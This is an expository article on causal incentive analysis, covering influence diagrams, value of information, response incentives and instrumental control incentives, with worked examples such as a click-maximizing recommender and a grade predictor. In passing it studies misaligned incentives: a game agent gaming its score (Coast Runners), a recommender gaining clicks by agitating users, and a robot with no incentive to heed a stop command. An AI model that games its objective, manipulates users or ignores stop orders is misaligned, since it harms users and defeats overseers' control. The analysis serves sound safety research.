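# Causal incentive criteria as a test of whether an agent optimizes what its principal cares about

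## Causal diagrams of an agent's decision problem

Causal incentive analysis is a method for predicting what an agent will do from the quantity it maximizes and the causal workings of the world it acts in. Everitt, Hammond and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, which has developed much of the method, define an agent as any goal-directed system that acts as if it were trying to steer the world in some direction. This includes animals, people and organisations as well as some machines. The analyst draws the agent's decision, its goal and the causal links around them as a graph, and asks which parts of the world the agent will try to change. When the agent works on behalf of a principal, the analyst also asks whether those are the parts the principal cares about.

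The principal's utility function, U_P, assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. The agent's policy maximizes its own utility, U_A, in expectation, i.e. on average over whatever the agent cannot foresee. U_A can differ from U_P because somebody has to specify U_A and may get it wrong. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) describes an AI system that learned to play the boat-racing game Coast Runners for points. It scored by repeatedly collecting power-ups and did not complete the course. The points were its U_A, while a finished race was presumably closer to what its designers wanted.

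Predictions of this kind don't require looking inside the system. In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) assume only that the agent is "smart enough" to do what helps it attain its goals, and acknowledge that the resulting predictions are imperfect.

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) analyses a content recommender that picks posts to show a user, with clicks as its objective. The designers are happy for the system to learn what interests the user and show more of it, but they do not want it to show polarising material to make the user's clicks more predictable. The three main variables are the posts D, the user's opinion O after seeing them, and the clicks U. Posts affect clicks directly, because some appeal more than others, and indirectly, by changing the user's opinion.

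The paper leaves the exact functions open, so here is a set small enough to work out by hand. Let D be 1 for political posts and 0 for apolitical ones, and let O be 1 if the user ends up agitated and 0 if the user stays calm. Half of all users are persuadable (N_O = 1) and the other half are not (N_O = 0). The system cannot tell which kind it is dealing with. Then:

O = D × N_O

U = 4 − D + 5 × O

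In words, political posts agitate persuadable users and nobody else. A calm user clicks on four apolitical posts or three political ones, and agitation adds five clicks whatever the posts are about. Suppose the designers value the clicks that posts earn on their own merits and give no weight to clicks that come from agitation. Their utility function is then U_P = 4 − D, and they would choose apolitical posts. The system's utility function U_A is the whole of U. (From here on, U without a subscript P means the agent's utility.)

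### Structural causal models and interventions

The two equations, together with a rule for choosing posts, make up a structural causal model, or SCM. The concept comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. An SCM has four components:

- endogenous variables, which the modeller wants to reason about (here D, O and U);
- exogenous variables, one for each endogenous variable, which stand for background noise that the model does not explain (here N_O; the noise terms for posts and clicks are constant and can be ignored);
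- a function for each endogenous variable, which fixes its value given its direct causes and its own noise term;
- a probability distribution over the noise terms, which makes them independent of one another.

No variable may cause itself, directly or indirectly. All randomness comes from the noise terms, so once their values are fixed, every other variable can be calculated.

An intervention, written do(X=x), replaces the function for X with the constant x and leaves the other functions unchanged. This differs from observing that X equals x. Suppose the recommender flips a fair coin to choose between political and apolitical posts. An analyst who observes an agitated user can infer that the posts were political, because nothing else agitates users in this model. The analyst will therefore expect 4 − 1 + 5 = 8 clicks. Now suppose the analyst agitates the user by some outside means, do(O=1).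 This intervention removes the link from posts to opinion, so the user's state no longer gives any information about the posts. The posts are still political only half of the time, and the expected number of clicks is 8.5.

A variable's potential response is the value it takes under an intervention, written with a subscript. For example, O_d is the opinion the user would hold under do(D=d). It is 0 for every user when the posts are apolitical and equals N_O when they are political.

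Potential responses also let us answer counterfactual questions, which are about what would have happened if something had been different. In *Causality: A Brief Introduction*, Hammond, Everitt and colleagues do this in three steps. They update beliefs about the noise using what actually happened, intervene, and recompute the outcome. For example, if a user saw political posts and clicked eight times, that user must be persuadable. If the same user had seen apolitical posts, they would have stayed calm and clicked four times.

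Predicting the effects of interventions requires only a conditional probability for each variable given its direct causes, but counterfactuals require the functions. Carey illustrates this with a sprinkler and a lawn, using slightly more complicated numbers than those here. Suppose the lawn is healthy 90% of the time when the sprinkler is on and 10% of the time when it is off. One possible explanation is that 10% of lawns thrive only when dry and the rest need water. Another is that 10% thrive regardless, 10% die regardless, and 80% thrive only when watered. Turning the sprinkler on and off can't distinguish these explanations. But if the sprinkler runs half of the time and the lawn turns out healthy, the chance that it would have been healthy with the sprinkler off is 10% under the first explanation and 20% under the second.

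### Nested counterfactuals

To determine what the recommender gains from changing opinions, one must separate the effect of the posts that runs through opinion from the effect that does not. The nested counterfactual U_{X_d} isolates the first effect. It is the utility that would result if X took the value it would have had under decision d, while everything else ran as it actually did. For given noise, one first computes x = X_d and then computes U under do(X=x), leaving the decision itself at its actual value.

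Suppose the recommender actually shows political posts, and let the alternative d be apolitical posts. A persuadable user then has opinion 1 and clicks 8 times. Under apolitical posts, that user's opinion would have been 0. Using 0 as the opinion in the click function while keeping the posts political gives 4 − 1 + 0 = 3 clicks. An unpersuadable user is calm either way and clicks 3 times in both calculations.

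| User | Political posts (actual) | Apolitical posts | Political posts, but with the opinion apolitical posts would have left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuadable (half of users) | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| Unpersuadable (half of users) | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Average | 5.5 | 4 | 3 |

The last column is U_{O_d}. Its average lies 2.5 clicks below the actual average, and those 2.5 clicks are what political posts earn by way of the user's opinion. On their own merits political posts do worse than apolitical ones, by 3 clicks to 4. The recommender's preference for them therefore rests entirely on what they do to people. (The section "What an agent gains by influencing" turns this comparison into the definition of an incentive.)

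Everitt, Fox and colleagues, in *Incentives from a causal perspective*, picture the same quantity by giving the agent two copies of its decision. One copy affects the world only through the variable of interest, here opinion, and the other affects it in every other way. U_{O_d} is the value of U when the opinion-only copy is set to d and the other copy is left alone. Carey and colleagues give the example of a lecturer deciding whether to put a lecture online, which would affect test results both directly and through attendance. Their nested counterfactual is the test result when the lecture stays offline but attendance is what it would have been had the lecture gone online.

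Before the idea was applied to incentives, Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* defined the average change of this kind as the natural indirect effect. It also showed that the total effect of a switch equals the indirect effect of the switch minus the direct effect of the reverse switch. In the recommender example, the indirect effect on clicks of switching from political to apolitical posts is −2.5. The direct effect of switching back, with opinion held where apolitical posts would leave it, is −1. The total effect is −1.5 clicks, which equals −2.5 − (−1).

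A known weakness of nested counterfactuals is that they combine two incompatible situations. The user in the last column sees political posts but has the opinions of someone who saw apolitical ones. Carey reports the criticism that such cross-world quantities rest on assumptions that no experiment could test, even in principle. In the recommender, the assumption is that the noise terms are independent. If they are, one can calculate the 3 from ordinary experiments on posts and opinions, but those experiments cannot establish that the noise terms are independent.

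### From a causal model to a decision problem

So far the recommender's choice of posts has been a variable with a given rule. To ask what the system will choose, the modeller has to leave that rule unspecified. A causal influence diagram, or CID, is a causal graph with three kinds of node: decision nodes for what the agent chooses, utility nodes for what it maximizes, and chance nodes for everything else. Drawings usually show decisions as rectangles and utilities as diamonds. The graph has no cycles, and in most versions no arrows leave a utility node. An arrow into a decision node means that the agent knows the value of the variable at the arrow's tail when it decides. If there are several utility nodes, the agent maximizes their sum.

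The core of the recommender's diagram has the arrows D → O, O → U and D → U. Everitt and colleagues draw a fuller version with two more nodes, the user's original opinions and a model of the user. The original opinions affect both the influenced opinions and the model, and an arrow runs from the model to the decision. So the system chooses posts based on its model of the user, without direct access to what the user thinks.

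A CID becomes a structural causal influence model (SCIM) once the functions and the noise distribution are specified for every node except the decision. The missing function is the policy, which maps the agent's observations, plus some private noise that allows randomisation, to a decision. Adding a policy turns the SCIM into an ordinary SCM, so interventions and counterfactuals are defined as before. An optimal policy is one that yields the highest expected utility. In the small recommender, the system observes nothing, so a policy is just a probability p of showing political posts. Expected clicks are 4 + 1.5p, so the only optimal policy is to always show political posts. That policy gives the designers a utility U_P of 3, while the best available policy would give them 4.

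A theory of agents that make a single decision covers more than it may seem to, because a whole plan of action can count as one decision. Everitt and colleagues list supervised learning, bandit problems (repeated choices among options with unknown payoffs) and the choice of a policy in a Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent that acts step by step.

The arrows must represent causation, not just summarize the statistics. Suppose every user were persuadable, so that opinion simply mirrored the posts. A diagram without the arrow from opinion to clicks could still reproduce the statistics of every policy by making clicks depend directly on the posts, but it would omit the route through opinion. An appendix to *Agent Incentives* contains a pair of diagrams related in this way. Both satisfy the weaker standard of causality common in earlier work on influence diagrams, but only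 the fully causal one gives the right incentives. Choosing the variables and arrows in a real case is harder, and "How the answer depends on the way the model is drawn" covers that problem.

Influence diagrams were developed to help people make difficult decisions. In decision analysis, Howard defined the value of information in 1966 and Shachter the value of control in 1986, which measure how much a decision maker would gain from knowing a variable or from being able to set it. Pearl's causal models developed separately, and in 2002 Dawid combined them with influence diagrams in what is now the SCIM. Koller and Milch extended the diagrams to several agents, and *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) treats their work as the first synthesis of Pearl's causation with game theory. In 2019, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues used the graphs in *Understanding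 Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* to ask what an artificial agent would have an incentive to observe and to control. By 2021 the group had described this as a choice to "invert the perspective", using the diagrams to help an outsider predict what a trained system will do rather than to help someone decide well. Researchers in cognitive science had already used similar diagrams to model how humans make decisions. Carey thinks the approach fits AI systems better than people because AI systems, unlike people, are trained on explicit objective functions. The diagrams have since found other uses. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states its problem in terms of CIDs, and the method in *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025) has language-model agents build a CID of their task and reason through it before they act.

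### Reading dependence from the graph

CIDs are appealing largely because some conclusions follow from the arrows alone, without any functions. The basic technique is d-separation, which tests whether learning the value of one variable could give an observer any information about another, given what the observer already knows. It checks whether information can pass along any path between the two variables, where a path may follow arrows in either direction.

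Everitt and colleagues illustrate causal graphs with a burglar alarm. A burglar or a small earthquake can set it off, and when it rings, the security company calls. Suppose it also wakes the neighbour.

In the chain burglar → alarm → call, a call is evidence of a burglary. But an owner who already knows that the alarm rang learns nothing more about a burglary from the call, so knowing the middle variable blocks the path.

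Call ← alarm → neighbour awake is a fork. The call and the neighbour's waking tend to go together because the alarm causes both. Here too, knowing whether the alarm went off blocks the path.

In a collider, such as burglar → alarm ← earthquake, knowing the middle variable opens the path instead of blocking it. Burglaries and earthquakes are independent as long as the owner knows nothing about the alarm. Once the owner hears that it rang, news of an earthquake makes a burglary less likely, because the earthquake could explain the alarm. Knowing an effect of the alarm, such as the call, also opens the path.

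A set of known variables d-separates two others if every path between them is blocked somewhere. In the fuller recommender diagram, knowing which posts the user saw blocks the path from the system's model of the user to clicks that runs through the posts, because that path is a chain whose middle variable is known. The model is still informative about clicks, because it is evidence of the user's original opinions, which affect the influenced opinions and through them the clicks. This second path is a fork with the original opinions in the middle, so knowing them too blocks it and makes the model uninformative about clicks.

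If two variables are d-separated, they are independent in every model with that graph. Otherwise, they are dependent in at least one such model and, as Carey notes, in almost all of them.

### Admitting an incentive and having one

The same asymmetry runs through the whole theory of incentives. A SCIM *has* an incentive if the definition of that incentive holds for its particular functions and noise. A CID has no functions, so the most one can say is that it *admits* the incentive, meaning that at least one SCIM with that graph has it. (The papers of 2019 and 2020 say "compatible with" instead of "admits".)

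We can keep the recommender's core graph and change its functions. If nobody is persuadable, N_O is always 0 and political posts gain no clicks through opinion, although all the arrows remain. In a subtler case, opinion affects individual users' clicks but not the average. For example, agitation might add three clicks for half of the persuadable users and remove three for the other half, with the system unable to tell them apart. Political posts then bring in 3 clicks on average and apolitical posts 4, so the optimal policy is to show apolitical posts. If each user had the opinion that political posts would have produced, but still saw apolitical posts, some would click seven times and others once, and the average would still be 4. There is therefore no incentive to influence opinion in this model, although the graph admits one.

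Utility's dependence on a variable is not enough to create an incentive, because incentives are about what optimal policies do. As Everitt and colleagues point out, utility may depend on a variable without that variable changing expected utility or the utility an optimal policy can reach.

The rules that connect graphs to incentives are called graphical criteria. A criterion is sound if, whenever it rules out an incentive, no model with that graph has the incentive. It is complete if it rules out every incentive that can be ruled out from the graph alone. No other rule that uses only the graph can improve on a criterion with both properties, but such a criterion still gives only a yes or no answer and doesn't measure how strong an incentive is.

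A "no" is more useful to a designer because it holds whatever the details of the system, which are often unknown. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes that learning agents in practice have no access to the full SCM and must work from the assumptions in the diagram. To establish a "yes", the designer also needs numbers. Someone who knows only that posts affect opinions and that opinions affect clicks cannot tell whether the recommender gains anything by agitating its users. The answer in the worked example depended on the share of users who were persuadable (half) and the value of agitation (five clicks), neither of which the diagram shows.

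## What an agent responds to

In the worked example, the recommender chose posts without knowing anything about the user. Suppose it could find out beforehand whether a user is persuadable. It would show political posts to persuadable users, who then click eight times, and apolitical posts to everyone else, who click four times. The information would raise the average from 5.5 clicks per user to 6, a gain of half a click. The choice of posts would also now depend on the user's persuadability. Here the recommender both gains from knowing a variable and changes its behaviour when that variable changes, but one can occur without the other, so the theory has a separate concept for each.

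### Materiality and value of information

The simplest case is a variable the agent already observes, which means it has an arrow into the decision. An observation is material if deleting its arrow lowers the highest expected utility any policy can reach. Value of information extends this to variables the agent does not observe. The modeller adds an arrow from the variable to the decision and asks whether the new observation is material. The value is how much the arrow raises the best expected utility. In Carey's example, a player earns one point for guessing how a fair coin landed. A player who can see the coin always earns the point, and one who can't earns it half the time, so the coin's value of information is 0.5.

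The definition leaves out anything causally downstream of the decision, because adding an arrow from it back to the decision would create a cycle. The recommender can't choose posts based on the opinions those posts will produce. For a single agent, the value of information is never negative, since the agent can always ignore what it learns. It can be negative when there are several agents because, as Everitt, Fox and colleagues point out, an adversary who knows that the agent is better informed might behave more cautiously.

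The graphical criterion uses d-separation. An observation X is nonrequisite if the decision and the other observations together d-separate it from every utility node downstream of the decision. In symbols:

X ⊥ U^D | (Pa^D ∪ {D}) \ {X}

Here Pa^D is the set of observations and U^D is the set of utility nodes that the decision can affect. Any other observation is requisite. A diagram admits value of information for X if and only if X is requisite after the modeller adds the arrow from X to the decision.

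Everitt, Fox and colleagues illustrate this with the example of Mr Jones, who decides whether to water his lawn after reading the weather forecast and seeing whether the newspaper has arrived. The weather affects both the forecast and the grass, so the path forecast ← weather → grass is a fork. It is open because Mr Jones does not observe the weather itself. No open path connects the newspaper to the grass, so the newspaper is nonrequisite. Whether an observation is requisite also depends on what else the agent observes. If Mr Jones could see the day's weather in advance, the fork would be blocked and the forecast would be nonrequisite too.

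### Response incentives

The group's 2019 paper treated a positive value of information as an incentive. A year later, Carey and colleagues objected that this overstates what shapes an agent's behaviour. A pilot whose altitude sensors are beyond repair would benefit greatly from knowing the altitude, but the altitude cannot affect what the pilot does. Carey and colleagues proposed the response incentive to deal with such cases.

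A policy responds to a variable X if some intervention do(X=x) changes the decision for at least one setting ε of the noise terms, that is, if D_x(ε) ≠ D(ε). X has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it. The intervention comes after the policy is in place, so the agent cannot revise its policy. Mr Jones has a response incentive on the forecast, and also on the weather, which affects his decision through the forecast. If someone altered the forecast, he would water the wrong amount, which would still count as a response.

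The definition requires *every* optimal policy to respond, because actions can tie. On some days, watering and not watering might be equally good, and Mr Jones could then choose based on the newspaper without doing any worse. That policy is optimal and responds to the newspaper, even though his goal doesn't require it to.

To find out whether a diagram admits a response incentive on X, the modeller takes three steps:

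1. Test each observation to see whether it is nonrequisite.
2. Delete the arrows from all nonrequisite observations to the decision. The resulting graph is the minimal reduction.
3. Look for a directed path from X to the decision in the minimal reduction. The diagram admits a response incentive on X if and only if there is one.

The d-separation test can delete several arrows at once without discarding every copy of a useful observation. Suppose Mr Jones gets the same forecast by radio and by phone. Each copy is worthless to someone who has the other, so a rule that discarded every observation with no value of its own would leave him with no forecast. The test keeps both, because knowing one copy doesn't block the path from the other to the weather. Neither copy has a response incentive, since Mr Jones can rely on the other, but the forecast behind them does. Carey's thesis extends the definition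 to sets of variables, and under that definition the two copies together have a response incentive.

To prove that the criterion is sound, Everitt and colleagues take any optimal policy and modify it so that it always acts as if the nonrequisite observations had one fixed set of values. Given the requisite observations and the decision, the nonrequisite ones carry no information about utility. A decision that is best for one set of their values is therefore best for all of them, so the modified policy is still optimal. It uses only requisite observations, so if the minimal reduction has no directed path from X to the decision, X cannot affect anything the policy uses. At least one optimal policy then does not respond to X, so there is no response incentive.

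The completeness proof constructs a model with the incentive for every graph that passes the test. In a simple version of the model that Everitt and colleagues construct, a hidden fair coin S is either +1 or −1, and utility is S × D. The agent observes W = X × S, where X is normally 1. The best policy is to copy W, which earns 1 every time. If X is set to 0, W is always 0, so the agent learns nothing from it about the coin and expected utility is 0 under any policy. If the decision had stayed the same for every outcome of the coin, it would still have earned 1, so setting X to 0 must change the decision for at least one outcome.

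The general construction has to handle information that passes through colliders. It uses several coins, and some observations reveal only whether two neighbouring coins match. The agent can combine these observations with W to work out how the coin that determines its utility landed, but they are useless without W. The same construction also proves completeness for value of information, where earlier attempts had failed. Two other groups found that result independently.

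### The grade predictor

Everitt and colleagues apply these criteria to a university that uses a model to predict applicants' grades. In their diagram, race affects which high school an applicant attends, the school affects the applicant's education, and education affects the university grade. The predictor observes the applicant's high school and gender, and its utility is the accuracy of its prediction. Gender has no effect on grades in this hypothetical cohort.

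Suppose there are two racial groups of equal size, A and B, and two schools. Whatever their race, a quarter of applicants would attend the better school and another quarter would attend the worse one. The remaining half attend the better school if they belong to group A and the worse school if they belong to group B. A high grade is earned by 80% of applicants from the better school and 20% of those from the worse one. The predictor earns 1 for correctly predicting a high or low grade and 0 otherwise. Its best policy is to predict a high grade for everyone from the better school and a low grade for everyone else, which is right 80% of the time.

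Gender is connected to accuracy only through the prediction. The test treats the prediction, which is the agent's decision, as known. This blocks the path, so gender is nonrequisite and has neither value of information nor a response incentive. The high school is requisite because the path from school through education and grade to accuracy is open.

To test race for value of information, the modeller adds an arrow from race to the prediction. Every path from race to accuracy passes through either the school or the prediction, both of which are known, so race is nonrequisite. A predictor given the applicant's race as well as the school would still be right 80% of the time. But the minimal reduction contains the directed path race → high school → predicted grade, so the diagram admits a response incentive on race. With these numbers the incentive is present, because a change of race would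 change the school, and therefore the prediction, for half of all applicants.

If the university removes the predictor's access to the school, race no longer has a path to the prediction, so the response incentive disappears. But the predictor can then only guess, and is right 50% of the time. Knowing race would raise its accuracy to 65%, because 65% of group A earn high grades and only 35% of group B do. Race therefore now has a value of information of 0.15.

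| Variable | Value of information (school observed) | Response incentive (school observed) | Value of information (school hidden) | Response incentive (school hidden) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0 | Yes | 0.15 | No |
| Gender | 0 | No | 0 | No |
| High school | 0.30 | Yes | 0.30 | No |
| University grade | 0.20 | No | 0.50 | No |

The university grade is like the pilot's altitude. Knowing the grade would make every prediction correct, but it does not affect anything the predictor observes.

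### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017 that a decision about a person is fair only if it would have been the same had the person's race, gender or other sensitive attribute been different. For a sensitive attribute A, a policy is counterfactually fair if

Pr(D_{a'} = d | pa^D, a) = Pr(D = d | pa^D, a)

for every decision d, every set of observations pa^D and every pair of attribute values a and a'. Take an applicant from group A who attended the better school. The predictor is certain to predict a high grade. But two thirds of such applicants would have gone to the worse school if they had belonged to group B, and the predictor would then have predicted a low grade. The left-hand side for a low grade is therefore 2/3 and the right-hand side is 0.

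Everitt and colleagues prove that all optimal policies are counterfactually unfair with respect to an attribute if and only if that attribute has a response incentive. If there is no response incentive, some optimal policy never responds to the attribute, and that policy is fair. Conversely, suppose some optimal policy is fair. If it randomises, fairness constrains only the probabilities of its decisions, but this still ensures that changing the attribute doesn't change the set of decisions the policy might take. A policy that always takes the first decision in that set, in some fixed order, is still optimal and never responds to the attribute, so there is no response incentive.

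The absence of a response incentive guarantees only that some optimal policy is fair. If high and low grades were equally likely at one of the schools, the predictor could predict high grades for the men there and low grades for the women without losing any accuracy. Counterfactual unfairness is possible whenever the attribute causes the decision, even indirectly, and gender does so here because the predictor observes it. To rule out unfairness by gender, the university would also have to stop the predictor from observing gender.

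Hiding the school also has drawbacks. In the example, the predictor then does no better than guessing. Race also now has value of information, so the predictor would use any new observation that correlated with race. Everitt and colleagues suggest checking for value of information to catch this problem early.

It is also debatable whether every response to a sensitive attribute is unfair. Carey discusses admissions at Berkeley, where women were rejected more often than men because they tended to apply to departments with lower admission rates. The computer scientist Silvia Chiappa has argued that the college did not treat women unfairly, and that only effects along certain causal paths should count as unfair. A response incentive on race shows that race affects the prediction, but the university still has to decide whether an effect that arises through schooling is acceptable.

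### Wanted and unwanted responses

Whether an agent has reason to respond to a variable depends on its objective. *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (Carey, Lee and Evans, 2024) describes a recruiter who wants candidates to be hired. If a candidate's gender has no bearing on hiring once the recruiter has made a choice, the recruiter can ignore it. If gender affects hiring directly, it can be material, in which case the recruiter has to treat men and women differently to maximize hires.

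Suppose a principal wants a robot to respond to a stop command, which an overseer gives whenever the overseer sees danger. If the robot's utility depends only on how much work it finishes, and the danger does not affect the work, the command is nonrequisite and some optimal policy ignores it. If utility also depends on damage, the danger affects both the command and utility. This fork connects the two, so the diagram admits a response incentive on the command. The designers could also make utility depend directly on the command, for example by penalising the robot for working after an order to stop.

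The graph can rule out an incentive but cannot show that one is present, so it is less helpful to a designer who wants a robot to obey commands than to one who is worried that an agent will respond to race or gender. Even if the robot has an incentive to respond to a command, it might do the opposite of what it is told (see "Direction and strength of influence"). Everitt, Fox and colleagues suggest that future work examine when agents respond appropriately.

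### Several decisions

Treating an agent's whole plan as a single decision makes it impossible to tell which step an incentive belongs to. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt, 2022) provides the first complete criterion that keeps the decisions separate. It applies to soluble diagrams, in which the decisions can be ordered so that the agent can choose the best rule for each one without knowing what rules it followed earlier. An agent that remembers everything, or forgets only what no longer matters, always satisfies this condition.

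The modeller deletes nonrequisite links one at a time until none are left, since deleting one link can make another nonrequisite. The order of deletion does not affect the result. A link from a chance node to a decision remains if and only if the chance node has positive value of information for that decision in some model with the same graph. Nilsson and Lauritzen proposed this criterion in 2000 and proved it sound.

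Completeness is harder to prove for several decisions than for one because a later decision can make up for an earlier one. Suppose an agent earns a point if its second choice matches a coin. Seeing the coin before the first choice is worth nothing if the agent can also see it before the second. The 2024 paper by Carey and colleagues illustrates how the proof gets around this by adding a task. The agent's first choice now determines which digit of a hidden two-digit binary code it sees before making its second. With its second choice, it names a position in the code and the digit in that position. It earns one point if the digit is correct and another if the position matches the coin. An agent that sees the coin from the start can reveal the digit it needs and earn 2 points. An agent that sees the coin only before its second choice reveals the wrong digit half the time and then has to guess,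 so it averages 1.75 points. Seeing the coin before the first choice is therefore worth 0.25 points.

The theorem does not cover an agent's memories of its own past decisions. In a soluble diagram where the agent's first decision depends on nothing, the agent can settle on that decision in advance and does not need to remember it, but the criterion would still keep the memory link.

In insoluble diagrams, such memories can be valuable. Suppose an agent sees a coin before its first decision, and at its second decision sees only what it did the first time. It earns a point if the second decision matches the coin. The agent can always earn the point by copying the coin with its first decision and then repeating that decision. Without the memory of its first decision, it would succeed half of the time. Lee and Bareinboim proposed a stronger criterion for such diagrams in 2020, but it could not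 settle this case. Carey and colleagues show that one of its conditions is necessary, which means materiality is possible in a wide class of graphs that includes this one. They leave open whether the other conditions are necessary, and present some graphs that might help to show that the criterion is incomplete.

For response incentives, Carey's thesis shows that the single-decision test can still rule them out. The modeller treats every other decision as a chance node and applies the test to the remaining one. If the test finds no response incentive, there is none at that decision, whatever policy the agent follows at the others. ("How the answer depends on the way the model is drawn" discusses control incentives across several decisions.)

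More recently, *What You Earn from What You Learn* (Berker, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) uses decision trees instead of influence diagrams to calculate the largest factor by which extra information could multiply an agent's attainable payoff, across all possible non-negative payoffs. For example, if a used car is equally likely to be good or bad, an inspection can at most double the buyer's expected gain. A small factor limits how much the information could be worth to the agent, even if nobody knows the agent's goal. However, the factor is hard to compute. For an agent that remembers its past but lacks some information about its situation, deciding whether full information could reach a given factor is NP-complete, i.e. as hard as any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. For an agent that forgets, deciding whether perfect memory could reach a given factor belongs to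 a class of problems that computer scientists believe to be harder still.

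## What an agent gains by influencing

An agent may gain by changing a variable as well as by learning about it. Information can flow in both directions along a causal arrow, but influence flows only forwards. Wet ground is evidence of rain, but hosing down the ground does not make it rain. Everitt, Fox and colleagues point out that this makes control easier to identify in a graph than information, since identifying control mostly means finding directed paths.

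### Value of control

A variable has value of control if the agent could reach a higher expected utility by choosing the function that sets it. In symbols, X has positive value of control if

max_π E_π[U] < max_{π,g} E_π[U_g]

where π is the agent's policy and g is a new function for X. The agent chooses g and its policy together, but g can only use the direct causes and the noise term that X already had. The value of control is the difference between the two sides. For a single agent it is never negative, because the agent could always keep the old function.

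In Carey's coin game, a player who controlled the coin could always place it heads up and guess heads, so control is worth 0.5 points, the same as seeing the coin. In the recommender example, control is worth more than knowledge. Knowing whether a user is persuadable is worth half a click, while making every user persuadable would raise the average from 5.5 clicks to 8, a gain of 2.5.

A diagram admits positive value of control for X exactly when its minimal reduction, which leaves out the arrows from nonrequisite observations to the decision, has a directed path from X to utility. Mr Jones would value control over the weather, which affects his grass. He might also value control over the forecast, because he could make it more accurate. Everitt and colleagues distinguished these two cases in 2019, since control over a variable can either affect utility directly or give the agent better information.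 Mr Jones gains nothing from controlling the newspaper's arrival, because the newspaper could affect the grass only through his watering decision, and the arrow from the newspaper to that decision is nonrequisite. Shachter's 1986 criterion required only that X be a direct or indirect cause of utility, so it could not rule out the newspaper.

To prove that the criterion is sound, suppose the minimal reduction has no directed path from X to utility, and give X any new function. The changed model has an optimal policy that ignores nonrequisite observations. Under that policy, X can affect other variables only along arrows in the minimal reduction, so it cannot affect utility. The same policy would therefore yield just as much utility with X's old function, so the agent gains nothing from the new one.

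To prove completeness, suppose there is such a path. If it avoids the decision, let X normally be 0 and let each later variable on the path copy the one before it. Setting X to 1 then raises utility by 1. If the path goes through the decision, we can adapt the hidden-coin model from the previous section, in which S is the coin, the agent observes W = X × S, and utility is S × D. Let X normally be 0. The agent then always observes 0, learns nothing about the coin, and averages 0 utility. An agent that controlled X would set it to 1, choose D = W, and get a utility of 1 every time.

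In 2019, Everitt and colleagues called a positive value of control an "intervention incentive". Carey and colleagues criticised this with the example of a chess program. By the 2019 definition, the program always has an incentive to make its opponent resign at once, even when none of its moves could achieve that. Value of control shows what an agent would influence if it could, which may help designers decide what to protect, but it is a poor guide to what the agent will do with the actions it has.

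### Instrumental control incentives

Carey and colleagues therefore proposed a narrower concept, the control incentive, which the group's 2021 paper renamed the instrumental control incentive (ICI). It requires that the decision can affect X and that this effect matters for utility. The definition uses the nested counterfactual U_{X_d} rather than giving the agent full control of X, which would only measure value of control again.

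There is an ICI on X if, for every optimal policy π*, there is some set of observations pa^D that can occur and some alternative decision d such that

E_{π*}[U_{X_d} | pa^D] ≠ E_{π*}[U | pa^D]

The right-hand side is the agent's expected utility given what it has observed. The left-hand side is its expected utility if X alone behaved as though the decision had been d. In the recommender, the right-hand side is 5.5 clicks. When d is the decision to show apolitical posts, the left-hand side is 3 clicks. The two sides differ, so there is an ICI on opinion.

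This is the 2020 version of the definition. In the 2021 version, Everitt and colleagues define the incentive for one given set of observations and don't specify whether the inequality must hold for some d or for every d. It can't hold for every d, because there is always an optimal policy that makes a single definite decision for each set of observations, and the two sides are equal when d is that decision.

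Whether there is an ICI can also depend on whether the same d has to work for every optimal policy. Suppose agitation added two clicks instead of five. Political and apolitical posts would then both average 4 clicks, so every policy would be optimal. If the system showed political posts, giving users the opinions that apolitical posts would have left them with would lower the average to 3. If it showed apolitical posts, giving users the opinions that political posts would have left them with would raise the average to 5. The effect through opinion changes the average in both cases, but no single d shows this in both. There is still an ICI under the 2020 definition, because it allows d to depend on the policy.

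The difference between the two sides is the natural indirect effect that switching the decision to d has on utility through X. The comparison excludes the direct effect. For example, political posts directly reduce the recommender's clicks by one per user, but this doesn't change how much the posts gain it through opinion.

The definition requires a difference in expected utility, but that difference can be a gain or a loss. Suppose agitation added only one click. Political posts would average 3.5 clicks and apolitical posts 4, so the optimal system would show apolitical posts and agitate nobody. If users saw apolitical posts but held the opinions that political posts would have given them, they would average 4.5 clicks. There is still an ICI on opinion, because the system would gain from agitating users if it could do so without showing them political posts. An ICI therefore does not establish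 that the agent will change the variable (see "Direction and strength of influence").

### The graphical criterion

A diagram with a single decision admits an instrumental control incentive (ICI) on X if and only if it contains a directed path from the decision to a utility node that passes through X or ends there. In the example of the lecturer deciding whether to put a lecture online, the diagram admits an ICI on attendance. It does not admit one on student illness, which affects attendance but does not depend on the decision.

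To prove soundness, suppose no directed path goes from the decision through X to utility. Then either no directed path goes from the decision to X, or none goes from X to utility.

1. If the decision cannot affect X, then X_d equals X whatever the noise, so replacing X with X_d changes nothing.
2. If X cannot affect utility, then replacing X with X_d may change X, but utility stays the same.

In both cases U_{X_d} = U for every setting of the noise, so the expected values are equal too and there is no ICI.

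To prove completeness, suppose the graph contains a path D → … → X → … → U. Let the decision be 0 or 1, let every later variable on the path copy the one before it, and set everything else to 0. Utility then equals the decision, so the only optimal policy is to choose 1, which gives a utility of 1. If the decision were d = 0, X would be 0. Setting X to 0 while the decision stays at 1 makes utility 0, because the variables after X copy its value. So U_{X_d} is 0 while U is 1, and there is an ICI on X.

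This criterion uses the full graph, whereas the one for value of control uses the minimal reduction. Deleting arrows into the decision would make no difference here, because the graph has no cycles and a path that starts at the decision can't return to it. So any diagram that admits an ICI on X also admits value of control for X.

This does not carry over to individual models, however. In the copying model just described, there is an ICI on X, but X has no value of control because the agent already sets it to 1, the best value.

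Carey's thesis extends the definition to sets of variables, which helps when one variable can substitute for another. Suppose political posts make persuadable users both angry and anxious, and either emotion is enough to produce the five extra clicks. If users were only as angry as apolitical posts would have made them, but still as anxious as the political posts made them, they would click just as often. So there is no ICI on anger, and likewise none on anxiety, but there is an ICI on the two together. Someone who calculated the incentives one variable at a time would conclude that the system had nothing to gain from users' emotions. They could still see from the graph that an incentive was possible, since both variables lie on a path from posts to clicks.

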